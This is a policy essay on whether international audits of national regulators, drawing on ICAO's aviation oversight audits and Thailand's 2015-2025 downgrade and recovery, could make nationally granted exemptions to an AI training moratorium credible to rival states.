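# International audits of national regulators as a check on nationally granted exemptions to an AI training moratorium

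## Why a rival would doubt a nationally granted exemption

A training moratorium is an agreement between states to stop training AI systems above a stated level of computing power or capability. No such agreement is in force, but the idea is less remote than it was. In September 2026 the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development and put safety ahead of growth, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). The labs' promise does not bind governments, but researchers have been drafting agreements that would since at least 2023.

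Most of these drafts set the limit in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps a computer performs while training a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals and gave two reasons for this choice. Capability tends to rise with training compute, and outsiders can count the chips because they are physical goods from a concentrated supply chain.

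One of the most complete drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that believes superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to reach the lower threshold and about two years to reach the upper one. The ban would immediately rule out training runs as large as the one for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that the draft places near the state of the art in August 2025 and that took roughly three times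 the permitted maximum.

### What the drafts permit, and who decides

An exemption permits a named project to do what the general rule forbids, usually under conditions. There are good reasons to grant some. Scher and colleagues put the loss of beneficial AI capabilities first among the drawbacks of their plan, and a model that reads scans or designs drugs might exceed the limit without bringing anyone closer to superintelligence. Safety research may also need exemptions. The draft suggests lifting the halt only after researchers have spent years successfully solving problems of alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), and some of that work presumably requires experiments on new models.

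There is also a political reason to let governments grant exemptions themselves. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. Finke is discussing exit clauses, but the argument also applies to exemptions, because a government that can approve a cancer model itself has one less reason to leave the agreement.

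The draft by Scher and colleagues allows exemptions, which it calls carve-outs, for uses such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A new international office, the Coalition Technical Body, would authorise each carve-out, and could even let a run exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling under its oversight. Above it would sit an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, and either could veto. For runs above 10²² FLOP, the draft also requires American and Chinese inspectors to be present at the training site and approve the run in writing before it starts. A permit from a national ministry would not be enough on its own, and the draft presumes that any development that breaks the limits without the Technical Body's authorisation is aimed at superintelligence.

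For the two states on the Council, this nearly removes the problem of trust, since each has its own people on site. It also requires a lot of them, because the developer must open all of its training code and data to the international staff, and the drafters list leaks of sensitive information among the plan's risks. Every other state would have to rely on assurances from the United States, China and an office those two control.

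An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), relies much more on national governments. Each state bans systems above 10²⁴ FLOP within its borders, with no exemptions for research or medicine. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, each state regulates for itself, and developers must show that they follow "appropriate regulations and safeguards". States report their own large concentrations of hardware and promise to negotiate later over access for independent evaluators and over an international agency to verify compliance. So even without an exemption clause, a domestic official decides whether a developer in the middle band has shown that its safeguards are appropriate.

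Scholefield and colleagues also rely on national bodies. Under their proposed treaty, AI safety institutes (the government offices that test advanced models) judge whether a model above the threshold poses an unacceptable risk, and the states enforce any pause. They reject an exemption for a joint international laboratory, which several other proposals grant. But they cite other researchers' observation that the most revealing tests need deep access to a model and security clearance, and that an institute may be able to run them only on models developed in its own country. The institutes would then have to accept one another's results.

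Neither Scher and colleagues nor Miotti would let a government waive the ban on its own authority. A negotiated treaty might well allow it, because governments guard military and commercial secrets and already license aircraft, reactors and banks domestically.

### States A and B

Suppose the moratorium bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, but each government may exempt safety research. A laboratory in state A applies to train a model with five times that amount to test methods for catching AI systems that deceive their users. A's national regulator, which applies the ban and grants exemptions, approves the run on the condition that the model stays inside one building and the laboratory deletes it after eighteen months. State B, a rival that would lose if A granted exemptions improperly, receives a two-page notice of the exemption.

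B cannot tell from that notice why A's regulator approved the exemption. The regulator's staff may have studied the application and found the purpose genuine and the scale necessary. They may have been overworked, or lacked the expertise to judge the application, and accepted the laboratory's claims without checking them. Or somebody in A's government may have wanted a stronger model and told the regulator to approve it.

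An exemption's stated purpose would do little to reassure a rival, because a model capable enough to be worth studying for deception is also capable enough to be worth using. Finke estimates the American lead over China at around seven months. With a lead that small, one or two exempted training runs might change who is ahead.

B can accept the notice and hope the exemption is proper, protest without evidence, or start approving "safety research" of its own. If it does the last, the moratorium dissolves without anyone having openly broken it. Finke assumes that the parties cannot physically halt one another's AI development, and concludes that the main reason to comply would be the damage a violation does to a state's reputation. An improper exemption avoids that damage because it looks lawful, so other states can't tell that there is anything to condemn. A suffers too, because if its regulator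 was honest, A would gain by proving it but can't do so with a two-page notice.

A rival state may doubt a nationally granted exemption because the regulator that grants it can be pressured or deceived at home. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by the advocacy group ControlAI that includes a twenty-year moratorium on the most powerful models, relies on independent national regulators to license developers. The essay *Local detours on a narrow path* tests that reliance against Chinese experience. It describes a slow slide in which laboratories and local officials press a regulator for small concessions, such as an under-reported training run or a deliberately weak test, until a frontier project is under way and the regulator is either unaware or complicit. Chinese regulators have been pressured and deceived before. In 2020 the securities regulator blocked the payments company Ant Group's stock market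 listing at the last minute, under pressure from the central authorities. During the clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors, and they stopped only when Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed them.

These cases show that regulators bend, but they don't establish that an AI regulator would bend on a training exemption. The author also expects regulators to fare better in democracies, where a separation of powers lets them enforce rules that the government dislikes. B would want evidence of that too, whichever state is A. The author's counterexample is more useful to B. China's nuclear safety agencies are not independent, because they sit inside ministries led by the Communist Party, yet by most accounts the civil nuclear sector is well regulated. The author credits competence, transparency and oversight,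 with international inspectors working alongside the national agencies. If that is right, outsiders who look closely at A's regulator could give B some reassurance, even if A's politics never change.

### What an outsider can check

Outsiders could check whether the law lets the regulator refuse an application, whether its staff understand training runs, and who can dismiss its head. The answers would mostly help them judge whether the regulator is careless. An agency with four examiners and no power to demand data will approve bad applications whatever its intentions.

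Auditors could read the file on a particular decision, including the application, the technical analysis, the conditions and the names of those who signed. A thin file would suggest haste. If the examiners recommended refusal and the agency approved the exemption a week later, that would suggest the government had intervened, although a careful government can keep its instructions out of the file.

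Or they could go to the data centre and establish what the chips did. Only this would reveal whether the laboratory had trained a larger model than its permit allowed, or run a project for which nobody had sought a permit. Scher and colleagues devote much of their effort to this kind of check. They would require every cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s to be in a declared facility open to inspection.

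An audit of a regulator is an outside review of how a national agency does its work, and it normally covers the agency's rules and staff. Auditors may pull individual files to learn how the agency works, but they do not decide the applications again. They mostly do not examine what happens on the regulated firms' premises. An audit of A's regulator would therefore give B the most evidence about the possibility that worries B least.

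Audits still have some value to B despite that limit, because a weak regulator is a real danger and a strong one is harder to pressure in secret. One proposal for an international body to certify states' AI regulation already includes the idea. It is also possible to quantify how much a clean report should lower B's suspicion. The best evidence on what audits achieve comes from three fields in which states have submitted their regulators to outside review for years.

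### Three systems of outside review

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency that sets standards for civil aviation. National authorities, not ICAO, license airlines and pilots. ICAO's Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) reviews those authorities to assess what ICAO describes as the state's capability to provide safety oversight. The programme began in January 1999, after widespread concern about the quality of national oversight, and its audits were "regular and mandatory" from the start. By January 2025, ICAO had carried out audits or related activities in 187 of its 193 member states, so the mandatory programme had still not reached six of them.

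The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an autonomous organisation within the UN system, is better known for inspecting nuclear facilities than for reviewing regulators. Its inspectors monitor more than 700 declared facilities under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which is comparable to inspecting data centres under an AI moratorium. The IAEA's separate Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) brings in regulators from other countries to review a national regulator's work on nuclear safety, but only when that country's government asks. The IAEA rejects the word "audit" for these reviews, though they fit the definition above.

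The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Its reviews, called mutual evaluations, cover a whole country, including its laws, police and prosecutors as well as the agencies that supervise banks. Experts from other countries conduct the reviews, and FATF members adopt the reports in plenary. The FATF is not based on a treaty, but states must accept evaluation as a condition of membership.

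### Four questions for each case

Whether any of this would help B depends on details that the official descriptions leave out, and four questions bring them to the surface.

B would want to know whether the state could refuse or delay a review, since a government with something to hide will want to do one or the other. A large training run can finish in months, so for B a delay may amount to a refusal.

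If B knows only that a review took place, it cannot tell which of its three stories the reviewers could have ruled out. That depends on whether they worked from documents that the agency chose, interviewed its staff in private, or picked their own files from the archive.

A rival state is not present at the audit, so it learns only what the published report discloses. If the audited state controls publication, it can withhold the findings the rival most needs.

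A state may carry on as before even after reviewers find a serious failure, describe it accurately and publish it in full. If it can do so without consequences, A's government has little reason to fear the next review when it decides whether to pressure its regulator.

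## How ICAO audits aviation regulators and the exemptions they grant

In ICAO's first reviews of national regulators, which began in 1996, assessors visited states that volunteered and gave the full report only to the state concerned, according to ICAO's *Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Manual* (2011). Other members received a summary. In the first two years the assessors found numerous deficiencies. The heads of national aviation authorities met in Montreal in 1997 to discuss a response, and in 1998 the ICAO Assembly voted for the mandatory programme, USOAP.

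The first USOAP audits, from January 1999, covered the licensing of pilots and other staff, aircraft operations and airworthiness. In 2005 ICAO widened the audits to all of its safety standards and planned about forty a year, with every member state to be audited at least once by the end of 2010. Since January 2013 it has used what it calls a continuous monitoring approach, in which it constantly gathers information about every state's oversight and sends auditors where that information suggests problems. ICAO made the change to use its resources better and spare states repeated audits. As a result, a state with a good record can go a very long time without an audit.

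### From the schedule to the score

ICAO chooses which states to audit based on each state's last score, the date of its last audit, its traffic and accident rate, its progress on old deficiencies and any open safety warning, according to ICAO's *USOAP Continuous Monitoring Approach (CMA) Workshop* (2023), a set of training slides. It also considers whether the state has postponed an earlier visit. Each June, ICAO announces which states it intends to audit the following year, so a regulator has about six months or more to prepare its files.

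The state then fills in a questionnaire about its aviation industry and grades itself on the questions the auditors will ask. ICAO does not verify these answers but uses them to decide what the audit should cover.

The auditors work through a standard list of "protocol questions". The 2020 edition, used for the audits of 2022 to 2024, has 790 questions in eight areas: legislation, the organisation of the aviation authority, personnel licensing, aircraft operations, airworthiness, accident investigation, air navigation services (which include air traffic control) and aerodromes. Airworthiness has 186 questions and legislation has 23.

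Each question also tests one of eight "critical elements", the parts that ICAO thinks every oversight system needs. Five concern what the state has set up: an aviation law, detailed regulations, an agency with money and defined duties, qualified technical staff, and guidance and equipment for those staff. The other three concern whether the agency checks that people and companies meet the requirements before it licenses them, keeps inspecting them afterwards, and makes sure the problems it finds are fixed. There are 392 questions on the first five elements and 398 on the other three.

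ICAO puts the burden of proof on the state, a rule it sums up as "show me". If a state cannot produce enough evidence that it meets a requirement, the auditor marks the question "not satisfactory". Auditors can settle 265 of the questions from documents alone. For the other 525 they have to visit the country, where they check samples rather than every file.

Each unsatisfactory answer produces one finding. According to ICAO's *Evolution of the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) Continuous Monitoring Approach* (2025), the state has 45 days to comment on the draft findings. It also submits a plan for correcting them. Once the state reports that it has carried out the plan, ICAO checks the evidence. It can do this from its headquarters if the finding concerns a law or written procedure, but it usually has to send a team if the finding concerns practice. ICAO changes the answer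 to "satisfactory" and raises the state's score only after this check.

That score, which ICAO calls effective implementation, is a simple percentage:

Effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

ICAO leaves out questions that do not apply, such as those on aircraft design in a country that designs no aircraft. If 700 questions apply to a state and the auditors mark 560 of them satisfactory, the score is 560 ÷ 700, or 80%. If the regulator then fails one more question, about how it grants exemptions, the score falls to 559 ÷ 700, or 79.86%.

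Someone who saw only a regulator's audit score could not tell that it waives rules without assessing the risk. Every question carries the same weight, so this failing lowers the score by 0.14 points, the same as a failing on a question about its accident investigators' office equipment. ICAO has partly addressed this by marking 212 questions as priorities, because they bear most directly on operational safety, and calculating a separate score for them. But a rival interested in exemptions would still have to read the audit findings.

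All ICAO member states can read ICAO's audit reports on a restricted website and search the individual findings, along with notes on the evidence that the auditors reviewed. They have had full access to audit results since 2005; before that, they received summaries. The public can compare states' scores by category on ICAO's interactive web page, *Safety Audit Results*, but a state's full audit report becomes public only if the state agrees.

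### Significant safety concerns

ICAO raises a significant safety concern when a state creates an immediate risk to international aviation by letting the holder of a licence or approval keep using it without meeting the minimum requirements. Such failures are too urgent to leave to a corrective plan. ICAO might raise a concern of this kind if a regulator certified airlines without checking their maintenance.

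The evidence can come from an audit, a follow-up visit or a mandatory information request, in which ICAO demands documents without visiting. ICAO made four such requests between 2022 and 2024. Every participating state has signed an agreement that obliges it to answer. If the reply is late, unclear or incomplete, ICAO can issue a finding or, where the facts justify it, a significant safety concern. An AI training exemption might last only eighteen months, so such a request would probably help state B more than an ICAO-style audit scheduled the previous June.

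Since 2006 ICAO has notified all member states of these concerns through a fast-track procedure, with full technical details. It began informing the public in January 2014, according to its *Strategic Objective — Safety — Safety Monitoring*. The standard public notice names the state and the part of aviation it has failed to oversee properly, then adds that this "does not necessarily indicate a particular safety deficiency" in the airlines or airports themselves. The state promises to report regularly on its progress.

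ICAO (2025) counted eleven new concerns in 2022–2024 and five that states resolved. Nine remained open at the end of 2024, including one from 2018. They affected Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Zimbabwe and Russia, which had re-registered leased foreign aircraft. Thailand had received a similar warning in 2015.

ICAO's warnings have force because other governments can act on them, though ICAO does not ground airlines itself. Some governments also assess foreign regulators themselves. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, rates foreign regulators against ICAO's standards if their airlines fly to the United States or want to carry an American airline's code on their flights. The rating is Category 1, or Category 2 if the regulator falls short. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024) describes the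 published rating as a notice to American travellers.

ICAO is less open about security than about safety. It runs a separate audit programme for protection against hijacking and similar threats, and posts significant security concerns only on a secure portal. Between 2022 and 2024, states dealt with seventeen preliminary concerns before ICAO had posted them on the portal. Governments would probably want the same confidentiality for AI training runs, and B would then lose much of what makes the safety audits useful to a rival.

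### What ICAO has found about exemptions

Aviation regulators often grant exemptions when a rule doesn't fit a particular case and the applicant offers to limit the risk in another way. An AI regulator would grant them for much the same reasons. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, 35% of states had difficulty granting exemptions properly in 2022–2024, an improvement on the previous three years.

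Exemption decisions go wrong at every stage. In some states, aviation law provides no legal basis for exemptions. Others have a legal basis but lack a detailed policy or criteria for deciding who qualifies. Regulators accept requests without a sound written risk assessment, fail to review the assessment they receive, or grant exemptions without limits and conditions. In some cases nobody documents that an operator is departing from the rules, so the operator has an exemption in practice but auditors have no record of it to review.

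The results are worse in some specialised fields. More than 70% of states lack guidance and a working process for using risk assessments to justify exemptions from aerodrome certification requirements. An airport without room for a full safety area at the end of its runway, for example, might ask for an exemption and propose another form of protection. In most states the regulator would have no established way to judge whether the substitute was as safe. A number of states also lack procedures for assessing risk when they exempt shipments of dangerous goods. Only about half of states have set limits to protect air traffic controllers from fatigue, and only a quarter of all states have a process for accepting variations from those limits.

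B would learn from an audit like this whether A's regulator had criteria, required a risk assessment and imposed conditions, but not whether a minister had already made the decision. ICAO's figures give the share of states whose procedures are defective, but not how many exemptions regulators granted or how many they should have refused.

ICAO tests for outside pressure when it audits accident investigation. It checks whether the law gives investigators unrestricted access to the evidence and whether they are free from instructions. Only 44% of states have set up an independent investigation authority. Auditors could easily ask the same questions about the officials who examine AI exemptions. Other countries would learn something important if a country's law let a minister overrule these officials, but they would learn less if the law forbade it, since a government that wanted a stronger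 model might ignore the law.

Somebody also has to check that conditions, such as the deadline for deleting A's model, are met after the regulator has granted the exemption. Aviation regulators are often bad at such follow-up. In 45% of states, the regulator has no complete programme for inspecting the airlines it has certified. About 40% have no procedure for escalating from fines to restrictions or suspensions when an airline leaves a known deficiency uncorrected.

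### Notifying other states

Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO, requires a state to notify ICAO when its own regulations or practices differ from an international standard. This notice resembles the one A sent to B, but it covers a country's rules and practices in general and is not well suited to reporting a single exemption.

Just over 60% of audited states have an effective system for identifying differences and notifying them to ICAO. About 80% have trouble identifying the significant ones and publishing them in their Aeronautical Information Publication, the official reference work for people who fly in the country. ICAO attributes these failures to a shortage of qualified staff, complicated standards and the difficulty of judging one's own compliance. Honest states can fail to notify for any of these reasons, so a missing notice gives a rival poor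 evidence that a state has something to hide.

Differences are also recorded in more than one place. States can enter them in an online system, where other members can read the entries that a state has confirmed. But under the procedures ICAO put to its Assembly in 2025, an online entry is preliminary and does not count as the official notification under Article 38. The online compilation also omits differences that states notified on paper. A government that checked only one channel could easily miss a difference that another state had properly declared. A moratorium could avoid this with a single register in which an exemption has no legal effect until the state has entered it.

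### Whether the audits improve oversight

The average score of the 159 states with results under continuous monitoring rose from 62.47% in 2014 to 68.67% in 2024. The increase was uneven, as ICAO's averages for the eight critical elements show:

| Critical element | 2014 (%) | 2024 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 | +4.4 |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 | +9.1 |
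| Agencies and their functions | 60.8 | 72.6 | +11.8 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 | +14.7 |
| Guidance and equipment | 63.8 | 71.7 | +7.9 |
| Licensing and approval | 69.4 | 74.0 | +4.6 |
| Surveillance | 58.6 | 63.1 | +4.5 |
| Resolving safety issues | 55.1 | 57.1 | +2.0 |

States improved most at setting up agencies and hiring and training people for them. They improved much less at inspecting airlines and airports and getting problems fixed, which is what the agencies are for. Resolving safety issues had the second-lowest average score in 2014 and the lowest in 2024.

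Some of the improvement may come from states learning how to score well on the audits. In air navigation, ICAO's auditors often found that regulators had written technical guidance that mirrored the protocol questions but didn't tell inspectors what to verify or how. Such guidance can raise a regulator's score without improving its inspections.

Changes to ICAO's audit questions also affect the scores. When ICAO replaced the previous 943 questions with the 2020 edition, the global average fell by 1.53% although no regulator had changed its behaviour. That change makes the ten-year gain look smaller than it was. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2024) gives an average of 69.47% for 2023. The average fell during 2024, and ICAO has published both 68.67% and 67.71% for the end of that year.

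Successive audits of the same state are a better guide than the global average. Over ten years, the score rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.76 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.34. The net gain was 4.94 points per audit, which ICAO takes as a sign that the programme works. In 2022–2024, however, ICAO recorded 25 increases averaging 11.16 points and 17 decreases averaging 16.98, which works out at a net loss of about 0.2 points per audit.

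Between audits, ICAO's follow-up missions mostly re-examine questions that a state has already failed, so they tend to raise its score. A regulator that has lost its best inspectors may therefore keep a good score until the next full audit. Scores fell in 39 of the 89 comparisons, so B would be unwise to put much trust in a report on A's regulator that was several years old.

ICAO also cites accident data in support of USOAP. It took the lowest annual fatal accident rate from 1975 to 1999 and applied it to the growing traffic of later years. Actual fatal accidents were well below this projection. But this is evidence for USOAP only if the accident rate would otherwise never have fallen below that earlier low. Aircraft and other safety measures improved over the same period, and ICAO lists USOAP as one of several causes. Worldwide accident figures do not show how much each cause contributed.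 Comparing states that ICAO audited early with similar states that it audited late would be more informative.

### Postponements and the American audit of 2024

Although the audits are mandatory, a state can ask for a delay. In 2022–2024, ICAO carried out 97 USOAP activities and states postponed ten. ICAO reports that requests to postpone have become significantly more common. The problem is worse in the security programme, where states asked to postpone about 30% of audits.

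ICAO has tried to discourage states from postponing audits. A state should request a postponement at least 120 days ahead, and if it asks later without an exceptional reason, ICAO invites it to cover the wasted costs. ICAO lists postponements and the reasons for them in a plan that all member states can read. It can also respond to a postponement with a mandatory information request and, if appropriate, a significant safety concern. A moratorium could also use mandatory information requests, so that a state that kept auditors away would at least have to hand over its exemption files.

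ICAO's audits seem to be limited more by its own capacity than by states refusing them. It has 114 auditors on its roster, many of them on loan from member states, and it completed 36 full audits in three years. At that pace it would need about sixteen years to audit all 193 members once. The six members it has never audited are Dominica, Kiribati, Tuvalu, Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen, none of them a major aviation power.

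ICAO audited the United States in 2007, gave it a score of 91.13%, and did not audit it again until July 2024, seventeen years later. Between the two audits, Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, and investigators asked how much of the aircraft's certification the FAA had left to Boeing.

In *USOAP Audit of the United States*, an ICAO presentation for other states, American officials describe how they prepared for ICAO's return. They began in January 2023, a year and a half ahead. They made training videos for the staff whom the auditors would question, ran mock audits with FAA employees who had qualified as ICAO auditors, and looked for weaknesses that they could fix in time. They also worked out with government lawyers how to approve the evidence. Some of this preparation serves the purpose of an audit, because it prompts the regulator to fix weaknesses, but it also means that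 the auditors saw the FAA at its best.

ICAO sent twelve auditors from ten countries, according to Reuters' *UN Aviation Council initiates audit of US air safety supervision* (2024). The on-site audit lasted nine days, so if all 790 questions applied, each auditor had to settle about seven a day. The American officials complained that they had too little time and that auditors kept asking for large amounts of evidence at short notice. Those requests ought to reassure a rival country, since they suggest that the auditors did not simply accept the documents the Americans had prepared.

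The auditors raised no significant safety concern, as The Air Current reported from an internal FAA meeting the following month. At the time, lawmakers and safety specialists were criticising the FAA over its supervision of Boeing, a shortage of air traffic controllers and a rise in close calls at airports. The auditors could still have been right, because a significant safety concern requires an immediate risk. They could have issued any number of ordinary findings without raising one. The FAA could also have had good inspection procedures and still placed too much trust in Boeing. The auditors would have had to re-examine the FAA's decisions about Boeing in detail to discover that, and with seven questions a day they had no time to do so.

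## Thailand's aviation regulator, 2015 to 2025

ICAO audited Thailand in 2005 and gave its oversight system a score of about 80%. It did not do another full audit until January 2015, when the score fell to 34.28%, according to *Evaluation of the Country Portfolio of Thailand* (Farice and Tayyab, 2024), a review by ICAO's internal oversight office. CBS News' *Thailand's aviation sector gets downgrade from FAA* (2015) reported that Thai air traffic had doubled in a decade and that officials admitted the industry had grown faster than its regulators could manage.

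Governments that had read ICAO's findings restricted Thai airlines. Under that pressure, Thailand replaced its regulator and made its international airlines reapply for their permits.

### What was wrong with the certificates

An airline needs an air operator certificate from its national regulator before it can sell flights. Before issuing one, the regulator is supposed to check that the airline has trained crews, proper maintenance and workable procedures. According to JICA, Japan's development agency, ICAO's warning concerned how Thailand issued these certificates and authorised airlines to carry dangerous goods. eTurboNews' *Thai government ready to move fast to avoid humiliating ban* adds a third weakness, in how Thailand issued operations specifications, which set out what a certified airline may do.

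Thailand scored 10.71% on aircraft operations, according to ch-aviation's *Skills shortage delays Thai AOC approvals*. The regulator, then called the Department of Civil Aviation, had too few staff. It also had a conflict of interest because it ran the provincial airports it regulated, according to the trade magazine Payload Asia.

A Thai certificate was therefore poor evidence that an airline was safe, much as an exemption from an understaffed AI regulator would be poor evidence that a training run was justified.

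Accounts differ on how many significant safety concerns ICAO's audit of January 2015 raised. The new regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT), counts 572 findings in the audit and describes 33 of them as significant safety concerns. Farice and Tayyab describe only one such concern, so the 33 were probably the individual findings behind a single warning.

CAAT's *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* (2025) attributes the figure of 36 to an FAA assessment that began in November 2024, while ch-aviation (2025) attributes it to the FAA's 2015 downgrade. 10 Magazine reported in December 2015 that the FAA had 33 concerns, which may be a mix-up with ICAO's number. CAAT's account is the most reliable, since CAAT had to correct both sets of findings.

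### Restrictions before the public warning

ICAO first raised the concern with Thailand on 13 February 2015 and gave the country 90 days to submit a plan, according to ch-aviation's *ICAO officially institutes an SSC against Thailand*. ICAO rejected the first draft, and Thailand delivered a second shortly before the 14 May deadline. On 18 June, ICAO put a red flag beside Thailand's name on its public website. The transport minister suggested ICAO had agreed not to do this, but other Thai officials thought a deputy minister had misunderstood what ICAO told a delegation in Montreal.

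Foreign governments had learned of the concern three months earlier. A South Korean official said ICAO made the designation on 20 March, according to The Jakarta Post's *Thai airlines face scrutiny over safety bans new flights* (2015). Within a week, Japan had barred new charter and scheduled services by Thai airlines. South Korea also barred them, and both countries let existing flights continue if the airlines did not change the type of aircraft, according to Bangkok Post's *Japan Korea clip Thai flyers wings*. China stopped new routes and charters by the end of the month. Singapore stepped up its ramp inspections, in which officials check aircraft on the ground between flights.

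These governments could act because each decides which foreign airlines may use its airports. They also had a selfish reason, since a badly maintained Thai aircraft might crash on their territory. They did not need a public warning before acting. An AI moratorium could therefore keep its audit findings from the public and still put pressure on a state, if rival governments could read them.

Japan soon eased its restrictions temporarily, letting six Thai carriers fly charters from 11 April to 31 May, mainly to limit the disruption to passengers (Air Cargo News, *Japan lifts Thai ban temporarily*, 2015). In return, Thailand promised regular reports on its progress. By early May the Thai department was being criticised for not sending them, according to AIN's *Thailand breaks air safety agreement Japan* (2015). Restrictions hurt travellers too, so a government that imposes them may be tempted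 to lift them before it has seen any improvement.

### The American assessment

Under its International Aviation Safety Assessment programme, the FAA sends a team to the foreign regulator and discusses the results with the government before changing a rating. A country gets Category 2, the failing grade, if it lacks the laws needed to oversee airlines or if its regulator is deficient in an area such as expertise, record-keeping or inspections, as the FAA (2019) explained when it downgraded Venezuela.

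An FAA team that visited Thailand in July 2015 found too few qualified inspectors, a lack of qualified staff for the aircraft in operation and an incomplete manual, according to Payload Asia's *FAA completes Thai audit, cites 3 problems* (2015). Talks with the government ended on 28 October, and the FAA announced Thailand's downgrade to Category 2 on 1 December. The FAA had given Thailand the same rating in 1996 and lifted it a year later.

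Under a Category 2 rating, a country's airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but can't open new routes, according to AviationPros' *FAA Announces Revised Safety Rating for the Kingdom of Thailand*. FlightGlobal's *FAA sets Thailand set 26 tasks to reach Category I* reports that they also can't add capacity on existing routes, and that airlines that don't yet fly there can't start.

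The rating also limits code-sharing, in which an airline sells seats on a partner's flight under its own flight number. Shepardson (2025), in *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating*, reported that Thai airlines could not launch or expand American services through a code-share partner. In *ICAO SSC status could more than clip Thai carriers' wings*, an analysis from a Thai bank's research unit, Jaengprajak (2015) expected a downgrade to suspend existing code-shares with American airlines and bring extra inspections.

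Because the rating applies to the whole country, a well-run airline suffers for its regulator's failings and so has a reason to help the regulator improve. In mid-2015 Thailand's four leading airlines planned to raise 17 million baht, about $500,000, to hire foreign consultants to train the regulator's staff and the airlines, according to Jaengprajak.

A poor result in one audit can also lead to restrictions elsewhere. Thai PBS World's *FAA lists 26 flaws in Thailand's aviation standards that need rectification* noted, for example, that South Korea follows the FAA's ratings. The Philippines received an American downgrade in 2008, an ICAO warning in 2009 and a European ban in 2010.

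### Europe's decision not to ban

Thai Airways had more to fear from Europe than from the United States. The day after the American downgrade, its president said that its eleven European routes provided a third of its revenue (Bloomberg, *Thailand adds airline inspectors as it braces for Europe outcome*, 2015).

The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) visited Bangkok in November 2015. Its observations matched ICAO's, and it found the new regulator "relatively weak and overloaded". Even so, the EU did not ban any Thai airlines. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/2322* (2015) cited the government's commitment and early progress, and added that the safety information on the airlines themselves did not justify a ban. The European Commission told member states to prioritise Thai aircraft in ramp inspections and left open the possibility of a later ban.

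The EU again decided against a ban on Thai airlines in June 2016. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/963* (2016) records that Thailand's regulator, CAAT, had by then revoked one airline's certificate and grounded aircraft over safety problems. The EU may have had more influence by holding back than by imposing a ban at once, because Thai Airways still had European revenue to lose.

### A new regulator and new certificates

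The government broke up the old department on 1 October 2015. CAAT took over regulation, a separate department took over the airports, and the transport ministry took over search and rescue and accident investigation. Farice and Tayyab date the change to October 2016, but that must be a mistake, since EASA had visited CAAT eleven months before then. They also report that ICAO worked to persuade Thailand's military government to give civilian aviation experts more authority.

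CAAT still lacked inspectors. CAA International, a subsidiary of the British regulator, began supplying experts in April 2016 and also helped redraft Thailand's regulations. Japan, which had restricted Thai airlines in 2015, helped CAAT improve its audit technique, and France helped train its inspectors.

Recertification began on 12 September 2016, according to CAAT's *How Thailand lifts the red flag status*. Every Thai airline that wanted to fly abroad had to pass ICAO's five-phase procedure, which consists of a first enquiry, a formal application, a review of the airline's manuals, a demonstration of its operations and certification. Bangkok Airways was the first to finish, in February 2017. Only nine airlines had new certificates by 1 September 2017, when the rest had to stop international flights. Thailand's restriction on its own airlines was harsher than those Japan and South Korea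 had imposed on them in 2015, which allowed existing flights to continue.

ICAO's team returned from 20 to 27 September 2017 to check the 33 findings and 35 related ones. It also visited two recertified airlines (CAAT, 2017), so it did not rely entirely on the regulator's files. ICAO removed the red flag on 6 October.

The regulator was still weak. Of the 572 findings from 2015, 463 remained open, and the overall score had risen only to about 41%. Lifting the warning meant only that Thailand had dealt with the immediate risk, so a rival that took it for a clean report would have been badly misled.

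Thailand moved fastest on the problem that had kept its airlines out of foreign markets. By 2023 its audit score had reached 61.73%, below the world average of 69.32%. Thailand scored 22.2% on resolving safety issues and had certified nine of its 39 airports.

Thailand took much longer to regain Category 1, the top American rating. In February 2019 an FAA team went through 434 questions and found 26 failings, about 6%, according to CAAT (2019). CAAT stressed that the visit was technical help, not an audit. The formal reassessment began only in November 2024. In March 2025 CAAT and the FAA signed a record that all 36 findings had been resolved, and the FAA announced Thailand's return to Category 1 on 22 April.

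### What the restrictions cost

The American downgrade had little immediate effect on Thai Airways. The airline had already ended its last American service, from Bangkok to Los Angeles via Seoul, in late October 2015, according to ch-aviation's *US FAA downgrades Thailand to Category 2*. The route was losing money. A Category 2 rating would have let it continue, although ch-aviation's 2025 article suggests that the downgrade would have halted it anyway.

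Thai Airways later raised the idea of flying to San Francisco or Seattle, which Thailand's Category 2 rating prevented. But when the FAA restored the top rating in 2025, the airline had no immediate plans to resume American flights, so the lost opportunity was probably not worth much.

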